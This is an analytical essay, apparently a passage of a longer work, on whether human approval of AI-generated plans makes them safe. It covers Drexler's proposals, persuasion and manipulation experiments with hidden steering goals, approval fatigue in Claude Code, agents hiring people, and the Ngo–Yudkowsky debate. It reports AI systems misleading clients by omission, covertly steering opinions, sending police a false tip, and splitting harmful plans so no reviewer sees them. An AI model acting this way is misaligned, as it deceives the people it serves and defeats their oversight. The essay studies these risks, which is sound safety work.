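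Suppose plan A, replacing Norpack with two smaller suppliers, is worth 10 to the company. The system describes it accurately, and the finance manager would accept it half the time. Plan B, a new contract with Norpack, is worth 6. The system leaves out the five-year commitment in the contract, so the manager would accept it 95% of the time. If refusing a plan is worth zero, the expected results are

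- plan A: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- plan B: 0.95 × 6 = 5.7.

A system that optimises for results recommends plan B, but one that optimises for results given acceptance recommends plan A, because plan A is worth 10 if accepted and plan B is worth 6. Drexler explains that the expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how probable the action is. The second system therefore gains nothing by making acceptance more likely.

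Optimising for results would favour misdescribing plan A if that got it accepted 95% of the time, because the expected result would rise to 9.5. Under Drexler's rule, plan A scores 10 whether its description is accurate or misleading, so the system has no incentive to mislead but also none to be accurate. Developers would have to reward accuracy separately, for instance by comparing predicted costs with actual ones.

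Drexler's step also depends on what "given acceptance" means. It holds if the system treats acceptance as an intervention and scores each plan as if someone will carry it out whatever the circumstances. It can fail if the system treats acceptance as evidence about the circumstances. Suppose plan C is worth 14 if the warehouse has spare stock and 2 if it does not. Each is equally likely, and only the manager knows which is true. If acceptance is treated as an intervention, plan C scores 8 and plan A is better. But suppose the system words plan C so alarmingly that the manager accepts it only when there is spare stock. If acceptance is treated as evidence, plan C now scores 14 and beats plan A. The wording raises the score by changing when the manager accepts, although the company's expected result from plan C falls from 8 to 7.

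This problem arises in practice because a system trained on records of accepted plans learns to treat acceptance as evidence about the world. The counterfactual oracle avoids the equivalent problem because a random device decides which answers to erase, so an erasure carries no such information. Accepting plans at random would provide similarly clean data, but few companies would agree to make purchases that way.

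Conditioning also leaves out how likely the manager is to accept the plan. A plan worth 50 that the manager accepts one time in a hundred scores higher than plan A, but brings the company only 0.5 on average. Drexler suggests that the system offer several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, leaving out any that another option beats on every count. The client then makes the trade-offs. This is close to Karnofsky's tool AI, but specifies more clearly what the system should optimise. Many options may remain, though, and choosing which to show gives the system another way to steer the client.

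The accepted plan can still be unsafe. If plan A is worth 10 because it cuts costs in a way that ruins a supplier the company needs, evaluating each plan on the assumption that it will be accepted still favours plan A. Drexler acknowledges that avoiding such plans depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed.

### How much a conversation can move people

These arguments matter more because AI systems are good at influencing people when instructed to try. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The models were instructed to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. A conversation with one version of GPT-4o moved people almost 12 points further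 than a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Supplying a lot of information was the most effective strategy. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

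In one of the experiments, a model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The selection rewarded only persuasion, and nobody had asked for false claims.

Other changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive conditions would move people by 15.9 points, with about 30% of claims inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% inaccurate across all conditions. But the false claims may not be the cause of the persuasion, because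 telling a model to invent information produced more of them without significantly changing how persuasive it was. Checking every fact would therefore make such a system more accurate but might leave it almost as persuasive.

People also act on what these systems tell them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions. The experiment closest to business advice is in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a local equivalent, between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their choice. The model had a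 hidden goal of favouring one fund, while a comparison group read cards biased in the same way. People who talked with the model were more likely than the comparison group to reverse their preference and to stake the bonus.

Some of the models were told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others had the same hidden goal but were told not to deceive. On public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found these techniques in 30.3% of replies from the first group and 8.8% from the second, yet the two groups were about equally effective. A reviewer who looks only for manipulative language could therefore miss a lot of successful steering.

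Effects in ordinary use can be much smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot to use over several months. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much.

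The hidden campaign had few opportunities to persuade. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, usually as a short aside, and 40% of users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to prompt economic topics. Among users who received at least one argument about basic income, the estimated effect was still only 0.068. But in a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, and opinions moved by 0.168. A manager who asks for a purchasing plan has likewise already raised the subject, and will read the whole answer. The hidden campaign's small effect is therefore less reassuring for advice than for politics.

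### Systems that nobody told to persuade

In all these experiments, somebody had told the model which way to steer people. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested six widely used models without such instructions. 4,088 Americans either discussed policy proposals with a model acting as a discussion partner or talked with one about travel. About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American politics and 1.30 points on AI policy, although some of that is ordinary inconsistency in answering the same question twice.

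Hewitt and colleagues compared these changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens studies balanced material, questions experts and debates the issues. Across the 65 proposals, the models tended to move opinion in the same direction as the polls. Conversations about travel showed no such pattern, which suggests that much of the influence came from relevant information and arguments. Unlike the polls, the conversations did not bring people's opinions closer together. In a study of voice conversations, *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) also found that opinions shifted when the model had no explicit instructions to persuade, and that the size of the shift varied with the model's stance. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that Britons who researched political topics with ordinary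 chatbots learned about as much as those who used a search engine.

Models influence people without being instructed to, but this does not show that they choose their answers for that purpose, since an encyclopedia also changes its readers' minds. To test whether a system chooses answers for their effect, researchers would have to vary what it gains from readers' reactions and see whether its answers change. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar when they added a model that picked the most persuasive reply, but they had built in the selection themselves.

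Market competition may also favour advice chosen for its effect on the reader. Drexler warned that if developers compete for demand, advice optimised for appeal will often win even when it is harmful, just as attention-grabbing news often wins even when it is false. There is some evidence for this. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots, which tell users what they want to hear, endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people did, and users trusted and preferred these chatbots.

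Competition does discourage some kinds of steering. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whose chatbot had quietly argued against their opinions rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But if the finance manager already favours Norpack, an agent that finds reasons to stay with Norpack will seem perceptive, and the manager will have little reason to complain or look for another agent.

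## When people carry out the plan

A finance manager who accepts the purchasing agent's advice may carry it out personally, by phoning a supplier or signing a contract. The manager is then a human executor, a person who carries out steps that an AI system has planned. The argument for leaving planning unrestricted doesn't cover human executors, because its second premise is only about what the system itself does.

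To close that gap, the premise would have to be that every step of the plan passes a check before a person or software carries it out. Only some managers provide that check, and only in some situations, though the usual answer is that the manager does.

### Retyping the answer

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in a text chat how dangerous a very capable planner would be. Ngo proposed a system that only writes its plans down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked what difference the people would make if, for example, the system designed microscopic machines that a laboratory could build from DNA sequences. The system could send the sequences to the laboratory directly, or people could read them and retype them into an email, but the laboratory would get the same sequences either way. Yudkowsky presumed that Ngo didn't think the retyping made anyone safer,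 and asked where the difference in safety came from.

It can come from the people if what they do depends on what the plan would do. Suppose a share *h* of the steps in an agent's plans are harmful. A person refuses a share *c* of the harmful steps and a share *f* of the harmless ones. Among the steps that the person carries out, the harmful share is

*h*(1 − *c*) / [*h*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)].

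A typist refuses nothing, so *c* and *f* are both zero and the share of harmful steps stays at *h*. It also stays at *h* if someone refuses one step in ten at random. The company gets less done, but each step it takes is as likely to be harmful as before. The share falls only if *c* is larger than *f*, that is, if the person refuses harmful steps more often than harmless ones.

That requires recognising a harmful step and being able to act on the recognition, which gives five conditions:

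- **Understanding.** The person can work out what the step does from something other than the planner's own explanation.
- **Sight of the whole.** The person knows enough of the plan to notice harm that comes from a combination of steps. Someone who receives one instruction at a time, each based on the latest observations, doesn't.
- **Freedom to refuse.** Refusing doesn't cost the person a job or a fee, and the refusal actually stops the step.
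- **Time.** The person can examine the step before having to decide.
- **An alternative.** Something tolerable happens if the step doesn't.

The typist fails the first condition. Nobody can tell what a new kind of machine will do by reading its DNA sequence, so even a typist who wanted to refuse harmful designs would have to guess.

### Instruments and deciders

Criminal law has long distinguished people who carry out someone else's plan from people who make it their own. If a poisoner gives a nurse poison labelled as medicine and she gives it to a patient, who dies, the law treats the poisoner as the killer. Lawyers call the nurse an innocent agent because she didn't know it was poison.

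H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), analysed the opposite case, in which the second person knows the facts. If that person freely and deliberately exploits a situation the first person created, the act normally breaks the causal chain, and the harm is the second person's doing. A nurse who discovers the poison and gives it to the patient anyway, because she wants the patient dead, is no longer an instrument. Hart and Honoré did not count an act as fully voluntary if the person acted by mistake, under threat or under the pressure of a duty.

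Those exceptions resemble the conditions for a gate. A person who is mistaken about the step doesn't understand it, and one acting under threat isn't free to refuse. But the legal test determines who is responsible for a harm, whereas a gate has to prevent it. A buyer who knowingly signs a ruinous contract for a company breaks the causal chain, as does a malicious user who wanted the harm from the start, but neither prevents the harm.

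Innocent agency also assumes that there is a guilty person behind the innocent one. An AI system is not a legal person, and its owner may have intended only to lower costs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, lists as an open question who is liable when an agent gives a hired worker an unlawful or dangerous task. The legal distinction is still useful for describing a person's part in a plan, even when it can't determine who is to blame.

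### A buyer and five clerks

In the Norpack example, the purchasing agent's summary of the new contract leaves out the five-year commitment. A buyer who relies on the summary and signs is a deceived executor, like the nurse with the mislabelled bottle. A buyer who reads the contract, finds the commitment and signs because the price is worth it is a deciding executor. A third buyer has the contract on the desk but signs without reading it. A court would probably hold the company to its signature in all three cases, since courts expect businesses to read what they sign, but only the buyer who read the contract acted as a gate.

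Suppose the agent divides a different plan among five clerks. One lets the Norpack contract lapse, and another gives up the lease on the warehouse that holds two months' spare film. A third moves the spring order to a cheaper supplier, a fourth pays that supplier's deposit, and a fifth changes deliveries from weekly to monthly. Each step saves money and breaks no rule. Together they leave the company with one untried supplier and no spare stock, so a single late delivery stops production.

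| Condition | Person retyping DNA | Buyer with the contract | One of the five clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | No | Yes, after reading it | Yes |
| Sight of the whole | No | Mostly | No |
| Freedom to refuse | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, but with no reason to use it |
| Time | Yes | Until the offer expires | A few minutes |
| An alternative | Yes | The old contract, if it still runs | Leaving things as they are |

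Adding more clerks wouldn't help when each sees only one step and no single step shows the danger, because the chance that any of them notices is zero however careful they are. If five clerks each saw the whole plan and each had an independent 20% chance of noticing the danger, the chance that at least one noticed would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Companies divide the work of making a payment among several employees so that no single employee can steal. That works against a dishonest clerk, but it makes a bad plan harder to catch, because only the planner knows how the steps fit together. Separate limits on software agents have the same weakness, as in Wei and Xiong's example of the two purchases.

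The buyer's position is better, but earlier steps in the plan can weaken it. If the agent has already let the old contract lapse, which may have passed as a routine non-renewal, the buyer has to either sign the new one or run out of film. The person approving a plan therefore has to see it before the first step that removes an alternative.

### Keeping the strategic choices

People often object that human executors are slow, so competition will push companies and armies to do without them. Drexler replies that speed matters most for tactical actions, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, and he expects people to hand many of these to AI systems. Strategic choices take longer, involve higher stakes and often have no agreed measure of success. An AI system that can make an excellent decision can also offer a person an excellent set of options to choose from.

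A strategy chosen slowly can still allow a fast response. Drexler's example is American nuclear strategy, which officials have planned and revised over decades and which provides for a counterattack at very short notice. Similarly, the purchasing company could take a week to decide how much to depend on one supplier, then let the agent place orders within that limit in seconds. Drexler also argues that human oversight adds value to design work, because finding out what people want is part of the task.

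This is a good reply to the claim that people will have to give up strategic control, but it is less convincing as evidence that their control will be worth much. Drexler says that a decision maker under time pressure could scan the options and make "a quick, gut choice". That is safe if every option is excellent, but then the safety comes from the quality of the planner, and the person adds only a preference. If one option is harmful in a way that takes a day to find, someone making a gut choice won't find it, and some plans may be too complex for any reviewer to assess.

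The line between tactics and strategy is also not fixed. Drexler suggests that a human-approved strategy can allow the system great flexibility in unusual circumstances. But the more flexibility it allows, the more of the strategy the system decides. The five clerks' tasks were all tactical, yet the company ended up depending on one supplier, a strategy no one had chosen.

### Can people tell a good plan from a bad one?

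Drexler's division of labour requires people to judge plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers chose the tasks so that three plans were sound and three had flaws.

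The study divided participants into four groups. One could edit the plan, another could correct each action as the agent proposed it, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. All participants reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

Two groups couldn't edit the plans, so everyone in them judged the same ones. The published figures imply that these people trusted, on average, 87% of both the sound plans and the flawed ones. This makes *c* and *f* equal in the formula above, so filtering plans by these judgments would not have changed the share that were flawed.

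In the currency task, for example, the user wanted to make two exchanges, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it missed an exchange. Without editing, the task failed every time, yet 80–89% of people trusted the plan. When people could edit, success rose to only 10–13%.

People made some sound plans worse by editing them. On the alarm task, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when nobody intervened and 75% of the time when people could edit the plan but not the actions. Supervising the actions helped most on the Japan trip task, where the plan was sound but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its choices raised success from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, success was 54% with no human involvement and 56% when people could both edit the plan and supervise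 the actions. That difference was not significant, and involvement made the work more demanding.

He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting an agent that was wrong. The participants were strangers handling imaginary money, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, and people might take more care with their own money. The model is also several generations old. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but the remaining ones are probably harder to spot.

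Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's lead against other evidence. In a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and her colleagues, some participants had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when their other instruments, which were fully reliable, contradicted it. People without the aid monitored better, so a good adviser can make an otherwise competent person a worse check.

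### Approval fatigue

Many companies ask people to approve single steps as well as whole plans. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission requests. That alone proves little, since most of the commands are probably safe. But 62% of users have at some point turned the requests off, either entirely or for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off.

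Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous commands. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

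Putting the two human figures into the formula gives a rough idea of what such a reviewer contributes. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, and a person refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of the rest, the dangerous share of executed commands falls from 10 in 10,000 to about 8.9. In this example, the person does little more than the typist. The figures come from different groups of people, so this is only an illustration.

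The testers were working on unfamiliar code and had less to lose than its owners. Anthropic also sells the classifier as part of its product. The experiment tested the classifier only on dangerous commands, so the results don't show how often it blocks harmless ones. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these reservations to explain. In August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team subscribers. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. With the classifier on, people get fewer requests and have a reason to examine each one.

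Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. Participants in He and colleagues' study trusted nearly every plan. These results are compatible, since users can reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted, and people know their own wishes better than they know whether a plan will work. Both results fit Drexler's view that people contribute their preferences when they choose a strategy. Neither shows that people would notice the missing spare stock in the five clerks' plan.

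The company should therefore ask its manager few questions, and ask them when the answer depends on what the company wants. Asking "May we rely on one supplier for film?" is better than asking the manager to approve five separate savings. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also treats human judgment as scarce, and recommends planting errors to find out whether reviewers notice them. Wei and Xiong list the economics of approval requests among the unsolved problems in controlling agents.

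### Agents that hire people

A manager or clerk at least works for the company that runs the agent, but since early 2026 agents have also been able to look for strangers to carry out their plans. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February, lets software post tasks, choose workers and pay them. An agent that can't visit a supplier's warehouse could, in principle, hire someone nearby to photograph it.

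Much of what people have heard about RentAHuman is publicity. The site's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles. But according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a seller of AI tools, a researcher who downloaded the site's data found that more than 400,000 of 500,000 profiles were duplicates and that no profile showed any bookings. heise online's *Rent a human* reports that people also post tasks there, and that some nonsensical ones were probably meant to feed the excitement about AI agents. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that a WIRED reporter offered himself at $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him until he applied for tasks.

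*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026), one of two studies that counted the listings, collected 303 on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) were posted through automated channels, although a person can use those channels too. The listings offered about 12,000 places for workers, and requesters had filled 295 of them. Requesters had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker hired.

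*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 779 task listings on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot, under only 20 different names. Users or the platforms supply these labels. Requesters had cancelled 404 of the listings. The study covers what listings asked for, so it can't show how much work anyone did.

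The company has since told Y Combinator, a start-up investor, that it uses the service in live projects, including a laundromat managed by an AI system. Some of this may well be true, but the independent evidence shows a marketplace with many applicants, some automated posting and few confirmed hires. It doesn't yet show that AI systems regularly complete plans by hiring people.

The arrangement is still poor at catching harmful plans. Workers see a task description but not the task's wider purpose. They also can't reliably tell who is hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar checked the site's records and found that it labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including everyone who used an automated channel. A worker photographing a warehouse is in the same position as one of the five clerks, but has no colleagues to ask.

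Hired strangers are freer to refuse than employees, but their refusals don't stop the task. The WIRED reporter received ten messages in 24 hours after hesitating over an agent's offer of $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material. An agent could also ask someone else, and the median listing in February had 29 applications. If 29 people consider a harmful task and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing it, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%.

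The check therefore has to come before the task reaches the workers. The purchasing company can make its gate treat every hiring request as an execution step and hold it for review by someone who knows the whole plan. A $25 payment is far below the agent's spending limit, so a gate that checks only amounts would let it through. The marketplace can also screen listings. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple rules on their sample, and the rules flagged 52 listings as likely abuse with one false alarm. Such rules catch tasks whose wording reveals the abuse. A plan made of five innocent-looking errands would pass unless the marketplace could connect them, and if the agent posted each errand on a different site, each marketplace would have only one.

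## The argument that the danger lies in the plan

Even a person who sees all of a plan, understands it and is free to refuse it needs some good plans to choose from. Several AI safety researchers have argued that for very hard tasks, most plans that would work are dangerous, no matter who or what produces them. A plan harms no one until somebody acts on it, but if they are right, that offers little protection, because people ask for plans in order to carry them out.

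### The argument in four steps

The argument comes from two conversations. One is the 2021 debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky. The other is *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue that a writer called Raemon reconstructed from a talk with the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth. Put together, they give this:

1. Some outcomes that people want require a strong search over real-world plans, meaning a process that considers an enormous number of courses of action and keeps the few that would succeed.
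2. Most plans that would succeed gather power or cause harm that nobody asked for.
3. Reviewers cannot reliably pick out the exceptions.
4. So carrying out an approved plan is dangerous, whoever does it.

Wentworth asks Raemon to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and a plan has to contain a lot of information to respect them. The danger comes from which plans would work rather than from anyone's bad intentions, so it exists before any AI system chooses a plan.

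Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who moderated the 2021 debate, explained why a plan that reliably works behaves rather like an agent. To succeed almost every time, a plan for founding a company must cover whatever competitors might do, so that the company gets back on course after each surprise. Its steps must also fit together. A plan that trades five oranges for two apples, then trades those apples for four oranges, wastes an orange. Soares compared a plan without such waste to a laser, in which all the light travels in step. Theorems about consistent choice connect this kind of competence with having some goal, but they don't specify which one. A plan that corrects for surprises will also tend to correct for people's attempts to stop it, unless its designers find a way to make an exception for those attempts.

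Yudkowsky made a similar point by imagining a faulty time machine that outputs whatever actions will in fact lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no mind or desires, but following its output would be disastrous. He said that planners have such dangerous properties by default. Developers could in principle build one without them, but he didn't know how, and he doubted they would learn in time.

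### Ngo's objections

After the reply about retyped DNA sequences, Ngo compared his planner, which only writes plans down for people, to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that recognises objects. He suggested that since the visual cortex pursues no goal when it recognises a cat, perhaps a planner could also produce plans without pursuing one. He expected Yudkowsky to answer that training a planner on people's ratings produces plans that get good ratings, which are not always good plans. Yudkowsky instead answered that even if developers got exactly the plans they asked for, each plan would still be a route through future events to a chosen outcome. He compared a planner whose plans lacked that property to water that isn't wet.

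Ngo's next suggestion was a planner for hypothetical situations. Given an imaginary situation and a goal, it outputs a plan that would reach the goal there, and it isn't trying to change the real world at all. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system made sense and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He had three reservations:

- Training a system on hypothetical problems doesn't guarantee that it cares only about hypothetical problems.
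- A plan that would kill or corrupt its imaginary operators might do the same to the real people reading it.
- If someone enters the actual world as the hypothetical situation, the planner is working on the actual world, although nothing inside it has changed.

The last of these is hard to avoid in practice. If the finance manager asks how an imaginary company with the same suppliers, contracts and budget could save money, the answer is a plan for the real company.

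Soares then objected, on behalf of future readers, that the hypothetical planner describes plans that would work if someone executed them, whereas the frightening kind of AI system executes them itself. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but replied that the planner is "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the frightening kind. A shell command is an instruction to a computer's operating system, and this one would run the planner's output.

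Developers now routinely add the equivalent of that line. In the purchasing agent, the equivalent is the software that runs the tool calls, and the gate sits just in front of it. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the technical step is small. Whether the step matters depends on who can take it. A company that controls the software around its model can leave the line out, but it can't stop someone who has stolen a copy of the model from adding it.

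Ngo also proposed training planners to output only a short, high-level description, which would leave less room for anything aimed against the reader. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily build a safe system that printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!" But he argued that finding a short plan that is useful and that nobody has thought of already must take a great deal of reasoning about how the world would respond, and that the danger lies in that reasoning. His reply doesn't address one advantage of short plans, which is that a person can think about every step. But even a seven-word plan like "move all film purchases to one supplier" would leave the purchasing company exposed.

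Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its effort on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought 1% would be lethal in a system able to design microscopic machines. He thought the share would have to be so small, to be safe, that the system never finished a thought about how to kill its operators. At 1%, a system that did the equivalent of a hundred years of thinking would spend a year of it on manipulation.

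Ngo suggested that a system might learn very little about people if training rewards it much more for getting better at engineering than for modelling people. Yudkowsky answered that evolution rewarded humans for chipping flint and outwitting rivals, and the general abilities that resulted later let them build nuclear power stations, which evolution had never rewarded. He argued that, in the same way, a system trained only to drive red cars would also be able to drive blue ones.

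Ngo replied that evolution is a poor guide to how people will train AI systems. Each human has to relearn almost everything their parents knew, which favoured general learning, and our ancestors spent their days surviving, not solving maths problems. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, argues that people's intuitions about intelligence come from evolved intelligence, the only kind they had known. This seems a fair reason to doubt that a capable planner must want power, but it doesn't show that a planner trained on human writing, which is full of examples of manipulation, would know little about manipulating people.

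### Three claims that need different evidence

The debate moves between three claims, and an answer to one of them often gets treated as an answer to another:

- The plan is harmful if people follow it.
- The search is harmful while it runs.
- The planner is easy to turn into an agent.

Any of these can be true without the others, as some familiar cases show.

| Case | Is the plan harmful if followed? | Is the search harmful while it runs? | Is the planner easy to turn into an agent? |
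|---|---|---|---|
| The five clerks' separate savings | Yes | No, if the agent only read the company's own files | Yes, it already is one |
| Claude trying out tasks on live web pages | There was no plan for anyone to follow | Yes, it sent police a false tip | Yes, it already was one |
| A chess engine | No | No | Yes, with a robot arm, but all it would do is play chess |

The four-step argument supports only the claim about following the plan. Yudkowsky's time machine example also supports that claim, while his shell command example supports the claim about turning a planner into an agent. Ngo's planner, which only writes things down, would mostly remove the danger of a harmful search. Its plan might still be bad, but that is an objection to Ngo only if he claimed it couldn't be.

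The remedies differ too. A sealed environment protects against a search that does damage while it runs, and control over the model and its surrounding software protects against people turning the planner into an agent. Neither makes a harmful plan less dangerous once someone has decided to follow it.

### The question nobody asked

In an earlier essay, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth describes a plan that does exactly what the user requested. The user asks a future language model for a cheap fusion generator simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, the user shares it online, and the world soon has cheap, clean power. But the user never thought to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. It could, and the model would have answered truthfully if asked. Eventually other people notice, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

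Nobody deceives anyone in this story, and the model only answers a question, so a gate on its actions would have had nothing to block. Restricting the model to reversible actions wouldn't have helped either, because nobody can take back information once it has spread.

Wentworth argues that people want powerful AI for problems too complicated for them, which are also the problems where they are least likely to know what to ask. Anyone can see how a table saw might hurt them, but the dangers of a reactor design aren't obvious to its user. He therefore wants designers to build the safety check into the system, as some manufacturers build table saws that stop when the blade touches skin. A designer then has to think of the question only once, instead of users having to think of it every time. If each user has a 1% chance of forgetting a vital question, the chance that at least one of 500 users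 forgets it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

One commenter objected that nothing is inherently safe. The usual argument for tool AI is only that a tool doesn't work against its user, and the fusion story doesn't refute that. The commenter also pointed out that accidents become rarer as people learn from them. A disaster with a 10% chance of happening every year will almost certainly happen eventually, but if the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that it ever happens is only about 19%. But this only works if people survive the early accidents and can correct their causes, and they can't withdraw the generator design.

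Another commenter classed the story as misuse of a dangerous technology and proposed controlling access to such models. That would help, although the user in the story isn't misusing anything and would probably pass a background check. A human inventor could also have published the design without thinking of bombs. But AI can design the generator for people who could never have invented it, and they are less likely than an inventor to see what else it could do.

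A model that imitates human writing might even favour the careless inventor. Suppose 99 out of 100 people who discovered such a design would notice the danger and keep quiet. Any article beginning "How to build a fusion generator" would then come from the one who hadn't noticed, so a model asked to continue it would imitate that person.

One proposed remedy is for the system to help only once it believes the user understands the consequences. In the fusion case, it would keep discussing the bomb problem until the user understood it and approved. This would deal with the question the user forgot to ask, but it would leave one user to approve a risk to everybody else.

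### Which tasks need a dangerous search

Wentworth and Raemon use curing cancer as their example of a hard task. In the comments, Ngo kept their wording and substituted other tasks:

- winning a chess game against a grandmaster
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solving the Riemann hypothesis
- founding a billion-dollar company
- curing cancer
- founding a ten-trillion-dollar company
- taking over the United States
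- solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems do what people intend
- taking over the galaxy.

The argument is worded the same way for each task, but it is plainly wrong about chess, because chess programs beat grandmasters without acquiring anything. Ngo thought it was very likely wrong about the poem and guessed that it was wrong about the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to accept it for the galaxy. He wanted to know how agent-like the first system able to do each of the remaining tasks would have to be. It doesn't help to learn that a powerful agent would do terrible things if asked to cure cancer, since it would do terrible things if asked for almost anything.

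One reply in the same discussion was that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how entangled it is with the rest of the world. Chess is easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis is hard and isolated, and founding a large company is hard and entangled. Ngo pointed out that this leaves open how hard a task can be before it is too dangerous.

Isolation also depends on what the system may output. One commenter imagined an oracle that could give any advice on beating a grandmaster. It might suggest asking him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would realise that his opponent knew about an affair, and would lose on purpose. A chess engine can't recommend this because it can output only legal moves.

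Yudkowsky had already treated mathematics as a special case in 2021. He said that if a machine-readable proof of some theorem could save the world, he would immediately switch to working on that. He and Ngo identified three reasons science is more dangerous to automate than mathematics: people have to understand and judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it has to plan experiments. Analysing data from a particle collider that the system neither built nor ran would fall between the two.

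He wanted an achievement large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and he couldn't see how any of the safer tasks would do that. He joked that if a rock could do it, he could supply a very safe rock. So the claim that some outcomes require a strong search is about unusually ambitious outcomes, and a company wouldn't need such a search to spend 5% less on packaging.

#### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

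One task in the middle of Ngo's list, proving the Riemann hypothesis, now has a result. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes up to a given point can stray from a standard estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a known result on a related problem. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

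The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several different checking programs. No readable version exists. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

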